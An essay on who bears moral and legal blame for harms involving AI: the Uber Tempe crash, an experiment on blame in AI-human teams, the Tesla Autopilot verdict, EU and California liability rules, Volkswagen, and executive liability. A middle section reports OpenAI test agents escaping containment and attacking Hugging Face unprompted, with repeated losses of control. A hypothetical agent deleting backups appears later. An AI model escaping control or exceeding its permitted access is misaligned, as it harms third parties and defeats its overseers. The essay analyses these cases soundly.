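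In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) accept that she was negligent but point out that she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

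Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have put her phone down and she knew why she was in the car. It was fair to blame her, but Uber was also responsible because it had decided how many people would watch the road and how closely to supervise them. If a lone safety driver looks away 5 percent of the time, nobody watches the road for 50 of every 1,000 hours of testing. Adding a second person who looks away equally often, but independently, reduces that to 2.5 hours. The benefit would be smaller if the two distracted each other. Still, Uber could put a second person in every car, whereas punishing one driver leaves the next one alone with the same dull task.

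Other drivers have a better excuse. Porter and colleagues describe people who must agree, when they switch on a self-driving mode, to take over immediately if needed, though they often won't have enough time. A driver who gets one second's warning has a duty she can't carry out, and if she fails, whoever gave her that duty is more to blame than she is. Doctors can be in a similar position when a hospital expects them to catch an AI system's mistakes but also encourages them to defer to it.

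### Whom people blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, that tested whether ordinary people also shift responsibility toward a human who works with a machine. Each participant read that a team of two at a bank had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. Some participants read that both members were human, and others that one was an AI system. The story did not indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more of it on one particular human, either themselves or another employee.

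| Study | Participants | Whom they judged | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Another employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | | Another employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4, first person | 601 across both versions | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |
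| 4, third person | | Another employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 means a random participant with an AI partner takes more responsibility than a random participant with a human partner about 57 percent of the time. For a d of 0.71, the figure is about 69 percent.

The human's share of the responsibility was higher with an AI partner in every comparison. In the first study, however, people did not blame themselves more than the AI. They split the responsibility almost evenly with it, while people with a human partner put 59 percent on the partner. Working with an AI seems to have removed people's usual tendency to blame their teammate.

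Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as less free to choose its actions. In the second study, ratings of each member's autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 percent of the effect. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some participants may have been justifying their earlier answers. Two other explanations had less support. People with an AI partner didn't feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and judgements about the partner's mental abilities didn't explain the effect.

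The scale let participants divide blame between only two candidates. They could not blame the bank for rushing the team, or a developer for training the model on biased data, so the experiments can't show whether people would excuse a company. The researchers treat an even split as the rational answer, which is reasonable for two humans. But if an AI system can't bear moral responsibility, its share should be zero. Participants gave it between 35 and 52 percent, which is too much by that standard, although less than they would have given a colleague. Some may only have meant that the machine helped cause the mistake.

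Earlier research seems to show the reverse. Nyilasy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues for the finding that people blame AI more than humans for the same error, and other work on customers' anger at chatbots. They think the results differ because earlier studies mostly considered a machine or a human acting alone, whereas members of a team share one mistake. Both findings could be true. Someone might be angrier at a robot than at a nurse for giving a patient the wrong dose, yet blame the nurse if they were working together and she failed to stop the error.

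All four experiments used imaginary cases at a bank, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Nobody's job depended on the answers, so an employee who accepts 59 percent of the responsibility in an online survey might accept much less in front of her manager.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the resulting lawsuit as being about agents that "went rogue", which suggests that they betrayed a company that had met its own responsibilities. Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they cannot choose to act otherwise, and warn that people may talk of handing responsibility to a machine to escape their own. Air Canada tried something like this with its chatbot.

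People can study what the agents did without blaming them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to the three subjects in the title. They did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how good its own investigation and planned repairs were. Engineers need to study the agents' behavior to prevent another attack, much as they need to study metal fatigue after a plane crash. But people who read only about the agents will learn little about who set up the test.

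METR has asked for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents, including the "motives" behind the agents' behavior, according to The Decoder. These investigations would be more useful for assigning responsibility if they also covered who trained the agents, who decided how to contain them, and who was supposed to monitor them.

California placed the blame on the company when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares talk of "rogue" AI to science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack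 only when Hugging Face told it days later. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state considers OpenAI a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

The state still has to prove these allegations. The attack was foreseeable if OpenAI could have expected its agents to attack some outside system, even if it could not have predicted that they would choose Hugging Face, just as Matthias's elevator company could expect to strand somebody. Signs that agents had already escaped would be strong evidence of this. The state also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents OpenAI knew about before July support foreseeability. Incidents that came to light later may show that the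 danger continues, but not that anyone should have expected this attack.

The state also complains that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models during training and experiments. This can be reasonable, because a test of a model's abilities reveals less if the model refuses the task. But a company that removes the safeguards inside a model has to be more careful about containing and monitoring it.

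Other states, like California, place the blame at the level of the company. The Iowa Attorney General, who belongs to a coalition of states concerned about the attack, said that OpenAI "so badly managed a security test" that its "powerful tool" attacked another company. The word "tool" keeps attention on OpenAI, but it is a little misleading because this system, unlike an ordinary tool, chose its own target.

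#### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone, he added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. OpenAI thereby accepted a forward-looking responsibility to prevent another attack without conceding that anyone at the company was to blame for this one.

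Pusateri is right that the problem is widespread. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. But this is a weak defense of OpenAI, because if every lab knew that agents could misbehave, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. Each lab also decides for itself how to contain its agents and how closely to watch them. Pusateri has a better point if he means that California should investigate the other labs too. A problem at every lab is also a good reason for a law that covers every lab, which is a macroethical conclusion. Neither the wider investigation nor the law would settle whether OpenAI was careless in July.

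A company might go further and blame the race to build more capable AI. In a separate lawsuit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General anticipates this defense by presenting OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" as a motive for wrongdoing. Competition may excuse a lab for not pausing its research while its rivals continue theirs. But this excuse, like the engineer's excuse that someone else would have built the system, is much less convincing when the precaution takes little time or money. Suppose that monitoring every test would have delayed a model by a week, and that the nearest rival was three months behind. The company would have kept its lead, so the race did not force it to leave the tests unwatched.

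#### People inside the company

Blame could also fall on the wrong person within OpenAI. Suppose the company dismissed an engineer who was on duty when the first signs of trouble appeared. Her dismissal would be fair if she had recognized the signs and told nobody. If she reported them and her managers let the tests continue, she would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for their decision.

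California avoids this mistake by suing two OpenAI entities and naming no engineer. But it also blames an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and blaming a culture can obscure individual responsibility almost as much as blaming a competitive race can. Particular people approved the tests and decided how to monitor them, and someone may have seen the early signs and done nothing. The state has left room to add people later by including up to 100 defendants it has not yet named.

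Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for the harms it attributes to ChatGPT. His position alone wouldn't make him morally to blame for those harms, or for the attack on Hugging Face. Whether he is to blame depends on what he decided, what he knew, and whether he failed to check something a chief executive should have.

### Asking about one act at a time

Porter and colleagues propose a method that makes such mistakes easier to spot. Investigators complete the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and specify whether they mean causal, role, legal or moral responsibility. The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution, and the occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence.

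A race between companies is not an actor under this scheme. Investigators can list it among the causes, but they can blame only a person or an institution.

Moral responsibility has two stages. First, an outcome is "attributable" to someone who helped cause it and meets the control and knowledge conditions, which makes it fair to ask her for her reasons. Second, she deserves blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people expect from one another. The method also includes a check that the duties themselves are clear, suited to the situation, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. A driver's duty to take over within one second would fail this check.

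Porter and colleagues apply the method to an invented collision. An operator on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship and sees that it is heading for a ship with a crew. Before he can change its course, the connection fails and the ship starts steering itself. It is raining hard, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The collision-avoidance system can't identify the other ship in time. The other ship's crew expect the cargo ship to follow the rules for avoiding collisions, and by the time they realize it won't, they can't get out of the way, and several of them die.

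| Who | Act or omission | Control | Knowledge | To blame for the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sent no steering command | No, the connection had failed | Yes, he saw the other ship | No |
| Operator | Did not warn the other crew (if he could have) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he had a duty to warn them |
| Ship's owner | Left salt on the cameras | Probably | Probably, since poor images make a collision more likely | Yes, if the maintenance was careless |
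| Manufacturer | Judged the avoidance system safe | Yes, unless someone was under duress | Uncertain | Depends on what its tests showed |
| Avoidance system | Failed to identify the ship | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent | No |

The operator appears twice because he has an excuse for one omission but perhaps not for the other. Investigators who asked only whether "the operator" was responsible would have to give one answer for both, so they might blame him for a broken connection or excuse him for not giving a warning he could have given. Judging each failure separately would also help in the Tempe case, where Vasquez was to blame for looking at her phone but not for Uber's decision to remove the second crew member.

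The method also shows how convenience can distort blame. Porter and colleagues expect that the victims' lawyers may pursue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person could be extremely complicated. This may be a sensible way to win compensation, but it doesn't show that the people who worked on the cameras were more at fault than the people who wrote the software.

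The method does not rank the people on the list, so investigators still have to judge whose failure was worst. It also treats an institution's moral agency as ultimately that of its human members, so it would be hard to apply to the carmaker whose approval process became outdated over eleven years, perhaps without any current manager being at fault.

### Blame, repair and prevention

People may also assign responsibility differently because they have different aims. The philosopher Neelke Doorn (2011) distinguishes three perspectives in *Responsibility ascriptions in technology development and engineering*. The aim of the merit-based perspective is to find out who deserves blame. The aim of the rights-based perspective is to protect people from harm by others and to compensate them if it happens. The aim of the consequentialist perspective is to give responsibility to whoever can best solve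 the problem.

Doorn uses the development of a new sewage treatment technology to show that the aims of assigning responsibility can conflict, especially when the most effective assignment is unfair. She finds the consequentialist perspective the most powerful for engineering, but thinks fairness should still count.

The attack on Hugging Face raises the same conflict. Suppose Hugging Face could block similar attacks by spending $1 million on its defenses, while OpenAI would have to spend $5 million to prevent them equally well by containing its agents (these figures are invented). If only the total cost mattered, Hugging Face should do the work. The California Attorney General objects to arrangements like this, arguing that the public should not have to pay for protection from AI companies' unsafe experiments. One compromise is for OpenAI to pay for Hugging Face's new defenses. But the agents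 could attack other organizations too. If 1,000 organizations each needed $1 million of new defenses, the total cost would be $1 billion, and containing the agents at OpenAI would be fairer and far cheaper.

We cannot determine from any of these calculations whether anyone at OpenAI deserves blame. Finding and dismissing a careless engineer would not repair the damage or contain the agents.

Doorn suggests looking for fairness in the procedure for assigning responsibilities. One way to make that procedure fair is to consult the people who will have to carry out the responsibilities. Uber, for example, could have consulted its safety drivers before it removed the second person from each car, since they knew best how hard it is to keep watching the road while a machine drives.

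## How the law divides liability

Consulting its safety drivers would have made Uber's decision fairer, but a pedestrian hit by one of its cars would still have needed someone to pay her hospital bills. Courts have to decide who pays, often without knowing exactly who did wrong. Some of the rules they use require them to judge somebody's conduct, and others don't. The table applies five of these rules to the man with the mattress.

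| Legal rule | What someone has to show | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or company took less care than a reasonable one would have, and this injured him | Answers whether the conduct was careless |
| Strict product liability | The car was defective and the defect injured him | Avoids whether anyone was careless |
| Employer's liability | An employee wronged him while doing her job | Answers it for the employee, avoids it for the company |
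| Shares of fault | How much each party contributed, as a percentage | Compares the parties, but says little about how bad any of them was |
| Criminal liability | A particular person committed a crime, usually with a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Comes closest to blame |

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide what reasonable care requires. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a joint test of the carmaker's two programs would have cost $50,000, and skipping it created a 1 in 20 chance of a $5 million injury. The expected harm was $250,000, so the company should have run the test. The standard is objective, so a manager who did her best is still negligent if she fell short of it.

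For a faulty design, strict liability can come close to negligence. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The second test covers much the same things a careful designer would have considered. Strict liability still differs from negligence because the court judges the car rather than the designer's conduct, so it doesn't matter that nobody told the planning lead about unclassified pedestrians.

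An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a carmaker's programmer carelessly writes code that makes a car lose track of a child behind a van, the child's parents will normally sue the carmaker, which has far more money than the programmer. The carmaker pays even if it trained and supervised her well. An AI agent is not an employee, so when one causes harm, the victim has to show that the people who built or deployed it were at fault, or that it was a defective product.

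### From percentages to payments

Suppose a jury values the injured man's losses at $1 million. It puts 40 percent of the fault on the carmaker, 20 percent on a company that supplied part of the software, 30 percent on the driver, and 10 percent on the man himself for crossing a dark road without looking. The supplier has gone bankrupt, and the driver can pay only $50,000.

| | Jury's share | If each pays only its own share | If each is liable for the others' shares too |
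|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker pays | 40% | $400,000 | $850,000 |
| Supplier pays | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Driver pays | 30% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Injured man receives | 10% his own | $450,000 | $900,000 |

Under the second rule, called joint and several liability, the man can demand the whole $900,000 from the carmaker, which must then recover what it can from the others. The carmaker pays more than twice as much as under the first rule, although the jury's opinion of its conduct is the same. The choice between the rules determines who bears the loss when somebody can't pay. It seems fairer to put that loss on a company that sold a dangerous car than on the man the car injured, but the supplier's bankruptcy doesn't make the carmaker any more to blame.

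The percentages are also a poor measure of blame because they have to add up to 100. If a second supplier had made a similar mistake, the jury would have had to reduce someone else's share, perhaps the driver's, even though the driver would have been just as careless.

### The verdict on Tesla's Autopilot

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the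 plaintiffs.

The jury set compensation at $129 million, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). It awarded $70 million to Angulo and $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla owes only its own share, about $42.6 million. The other $86.4 million is McGee's share, and the plaintiffs can't collect it from Tesla, no matter how much he paid them in the settlement. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

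The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more safety features. The first would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this, the second would have used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and the third would have braked for objects outside the car's lane. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in 2019 had all of these features and that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

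The accelerator is Tesla's best point, because a car that follows its driver's input might not have braked for the parked car whatever its sensors detected. It is a weaker answer to the first missing feature. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had to steer, and he might have left his phone on the floor. The jurors had to judge how likely that was. What other carmakers sold in 2019 is relevant, but it does not settle whether the design was safe enough, since the Pinto met the standards of its day and was still unsafe.

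Florida law allows punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no fault. It also argues that a company can't have committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence if it followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risks and did less to cause the crash than someone else did. But a company can follow its industry's standards and still knowingly ignore a danger. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life", as Fortune (2025) reported.

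The verdict therefore contains two kinds of judgment. To award the $42.6 million, the jury had to find only that the car was defective and that the defect was a cause of the injuries, while the $200 million implies that the jury thought Tesla had behaved very badly. Neither figure shows which people at Tesla were at fault. The 33 percent share of fault also does not mean that Tesla was half as blameworthy as McGee, because the jury was comparing a defective product with a careless driver.

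Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or at least reduce it. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what Tesla would pay under each of its proposals.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages of at most three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages no larger than Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
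| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| No punitive damages, and total losses of $69 million | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Tesla is not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies like Tesla failed in committee in March, but according to Electrek, the Florida attorney general's office has since made overlapping arguments to the appeals court.

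In its brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from developing safer cars. A carmaker that adds one safety feature could be sued for leaving out others, some of which would create new dangers. For example, cars that brake for objects outside their lane may also brake for nothing and be hit from behind. The carmaker's planning team faced the same tradeoff with steam and plastic bags. The whole award is less than one day of Tesla's 2024 revenue of almost $98 billion, so a single verdict of this size is unlikely to stop the company from improving its cars. The Chamber's worry is more serious if such verdicts become common, since Electrek puts Tesla's total exposure to lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion. But a carmaker can also reduce that exposure by fitting the camera.

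### Europe's new rules

A European court could divide the same losses very differently under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A third party's role in causing the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so if a court found a car like McGee's defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, including the driver's 67 percent share. It could then try to recover some of this from the driver under national law. Only the fault of the victims, or of people they are responsible for, can reduce what they receive. The total would probably be much smaller than in Florida, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages and European courts usually award less for pain and suffering.

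The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. If a defective program makes a car defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the carmaker or the company that made the program, without working out how the fault divides between them. Companies also can't use contracts to limit what they owe her, which removes the protection that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability.

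Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption in both cases. According to the directive's explanatory part, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. These rules help people who were harmed by a product that many people worked on and who can't see how the company made it.

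The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant rejected by a biased model can't use it, and neither could the passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for that product.

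Matthias worried about machines that learn to do things their makers did not expect. According to the directive's explanatory part, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm the behavior causes. The maker of his robot dog would probably have to pay when the dog gallops into a child. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile these two provisions. The company would have a better defense if the dog did something that no expert could have anticipated than if the defect were the lack of a speed limit, which any competent engineer could have discovered.

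The European Union justifies liability without fault as a "fair apportionment of risk inherent in modern technological production". A company that profits from a product is usually better able than a victim to pay for its accidents, and can spread the cost over all its customers. This reason applies whether or not anyone was careless, so the child's parents can conclude from an order to pay only that the dog was defective. Before blaming anyone, they would need to know what the engineers knew and what they could have changed. People can also do wrong without being liable. A test engineer who deletes failed runs has acted wrongly even if the car never hits anybody and the matter never reaches a court.

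The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates conduct before an accident. It divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first. The provider must manage the system's risks, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the instructions, keep the logs and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The duties take effect in stages, and some of those for high-risk systems are among the last.

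That last duty should make it harder for a hospital to use a nurse as a moral crumple zone. If the hospital tells her to supervise the system but gives her no power to overrule it, the hospital, not the nurse, has broken the rule. The Act relies mainly on regulators and fines, and gives injured patients no general right to compensation. A patient would have to use the Product Liability Directive against the vendor, where a breach of safety rules can count as evidence of a defect, and national law against the hospital. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

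### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316 added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts.

In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no case in which a defendant had succeeded by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. Lawmakers wanted to rule the defense out before a court accepted it. Business groups objected that the bill might also stop defendants from presenting evidence about what the AI system did. To address this, the final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

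Those exceptions could change the outcome for the manager in the earlier example, whose AI agent deletes another department's backups over a weekend. She can't defend herself by saying that the agent decided to do it. But if she had only let it read files, and it deleted them by exploiting an unknown flaw, she can still argue that she could not have foreseen this, which might be enough to win a negligence case.

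AB 316 therefore prevents a company from blaming the machine, but it does not fill the gap that Matthias described, because a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. One of the bill's supporters told the committee that the bill would not make a victim's case easier to prove. A victim of unforeseeable harm must rely on strict product liability, if the system counts as a product, or go without compensation.

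### The engineers in the Volkswagen case

Criminal courts have to look for a guilty person, as they did in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. From about 2006, Volkswagen engineers developed software that recognized when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test. The car ran its full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

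James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, pleaded guilty and cooperated with prosecutors. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. That December the same judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who helped mislead American regulators, to seven years. Volkswagen also pleaded guilty and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

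German courts took much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced a former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and another defendant to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. All four could still appeal. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, chief executive when the scandal broke, had begun in 2024 but soon stopped without a verdict because of his health. He denied the charges.

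Liang was not a moral crumple zone, because he knew what the software was for and could have refused to work on it, even if he would have lost his job. The size of the scheme and the orders he received may reduce his blame, but they don't remove it. The order in which people answered for the fraud does look unfair, since an engineer was in prison more than seven years before the Braunschweig court convicted the former head of development. Liang lived in California, and American agents arrested Schmidt while he was on holiday in Florida. Most of the others were in Germany, which generally does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

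The case is also unusual because the engineers intended to deceive. In most AI accidents, as at the carmaker, nobody intends the harm and each person knows only some of the facts. A prosecutor who needs one guilty person may then charge whoever was closest to the accident, as happened after the Tempe crash.

### Suing founders and chief executives

Some families have sued the leaders of AI companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the founders were personally responsible.

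In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model. OpenAI denies causing their son's death. The parents' claim against Altman, like Florida's, needs evidence about what he did, because under ordinary American law executives are not liable for everything their company does, but can be liable for wrongs they personally took part in.

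Tsetis (2026), in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, wants the law to go further and hold AI leaders personally liable if they release a system that they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal. Tsetis ran a company that sold hair-growth supplements and now invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI. He says that personal liability made him look for risks that were not on any checklist, whereas AI leaders stand to make billions while their companies pay for their mistakes.

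Tsetis is right about the incentives, but he exaggerates when he says that nothing yet holds these leaders legally accountable, because courts can already hear claims about what they personally did. His proposal mostly fits the conditions for blame, since it targets executives who knew of a danger and had the power to act. He expects personal liability to make leaders want bad news early, but a rule that depends on what they knew also gives them a reason to know less, and some would tell their staff to put nothing in writing.

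American food and drug law can hold executives criminally liable for violations in work they delegated. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 because rats had got into one of its warehouses. Park said he had left the problem to reliable subordinates. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that he took part in the violation or intended it, as long as his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so.

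A similar rule for AI companies would stop executives from pleading ignorance, but it could also punish one who was not at fault, since the chief executive of a company with 10,000 employees can't check every test. A small fine for failing to supervise employees might still be acceptable, because it puts pressure on the right person without ruining her. But a judge should not imprison an executive because of her position, any more than a judge should have imprisoned Liang just for working on diesel engines. Before an executive can be imprisoned, prosecutors should have to prove that she knew of a serious danger, or deliberately avoided learning about it, and let the release go ahead.

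If the law made a "responsible AI officer" liable for every release, companies might use the post to create scapegoats. A chief executive could appoint a junior manager, ignore her warnings and let her take the blame. Legislators could prevent this by holding liable the people who can stop a release or set the safety budget, whatever their titles. They could also require companies to record who made each release and budget decision and what warnings that person had received. These records would protect a junior manager whom the chief executive had overruled, and would give prosecutors a reason to start with someone other than the engineer who wrote the code.

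Personal liability might also make executives too cautious. An executive who risks her own savings if a medical model kills ten patients, but gains little if it saves a thousand, may refuse to release it. Company insurance often covers executives' civil damages, which would reduce this fear but also weaken the incentive that Tsetis values. The risk of excessive caution is a good reason to limit personal liability to cases where executives hid dangers, ignored warnings or seriously failed to supervise, and to make the company pay for other accidents.
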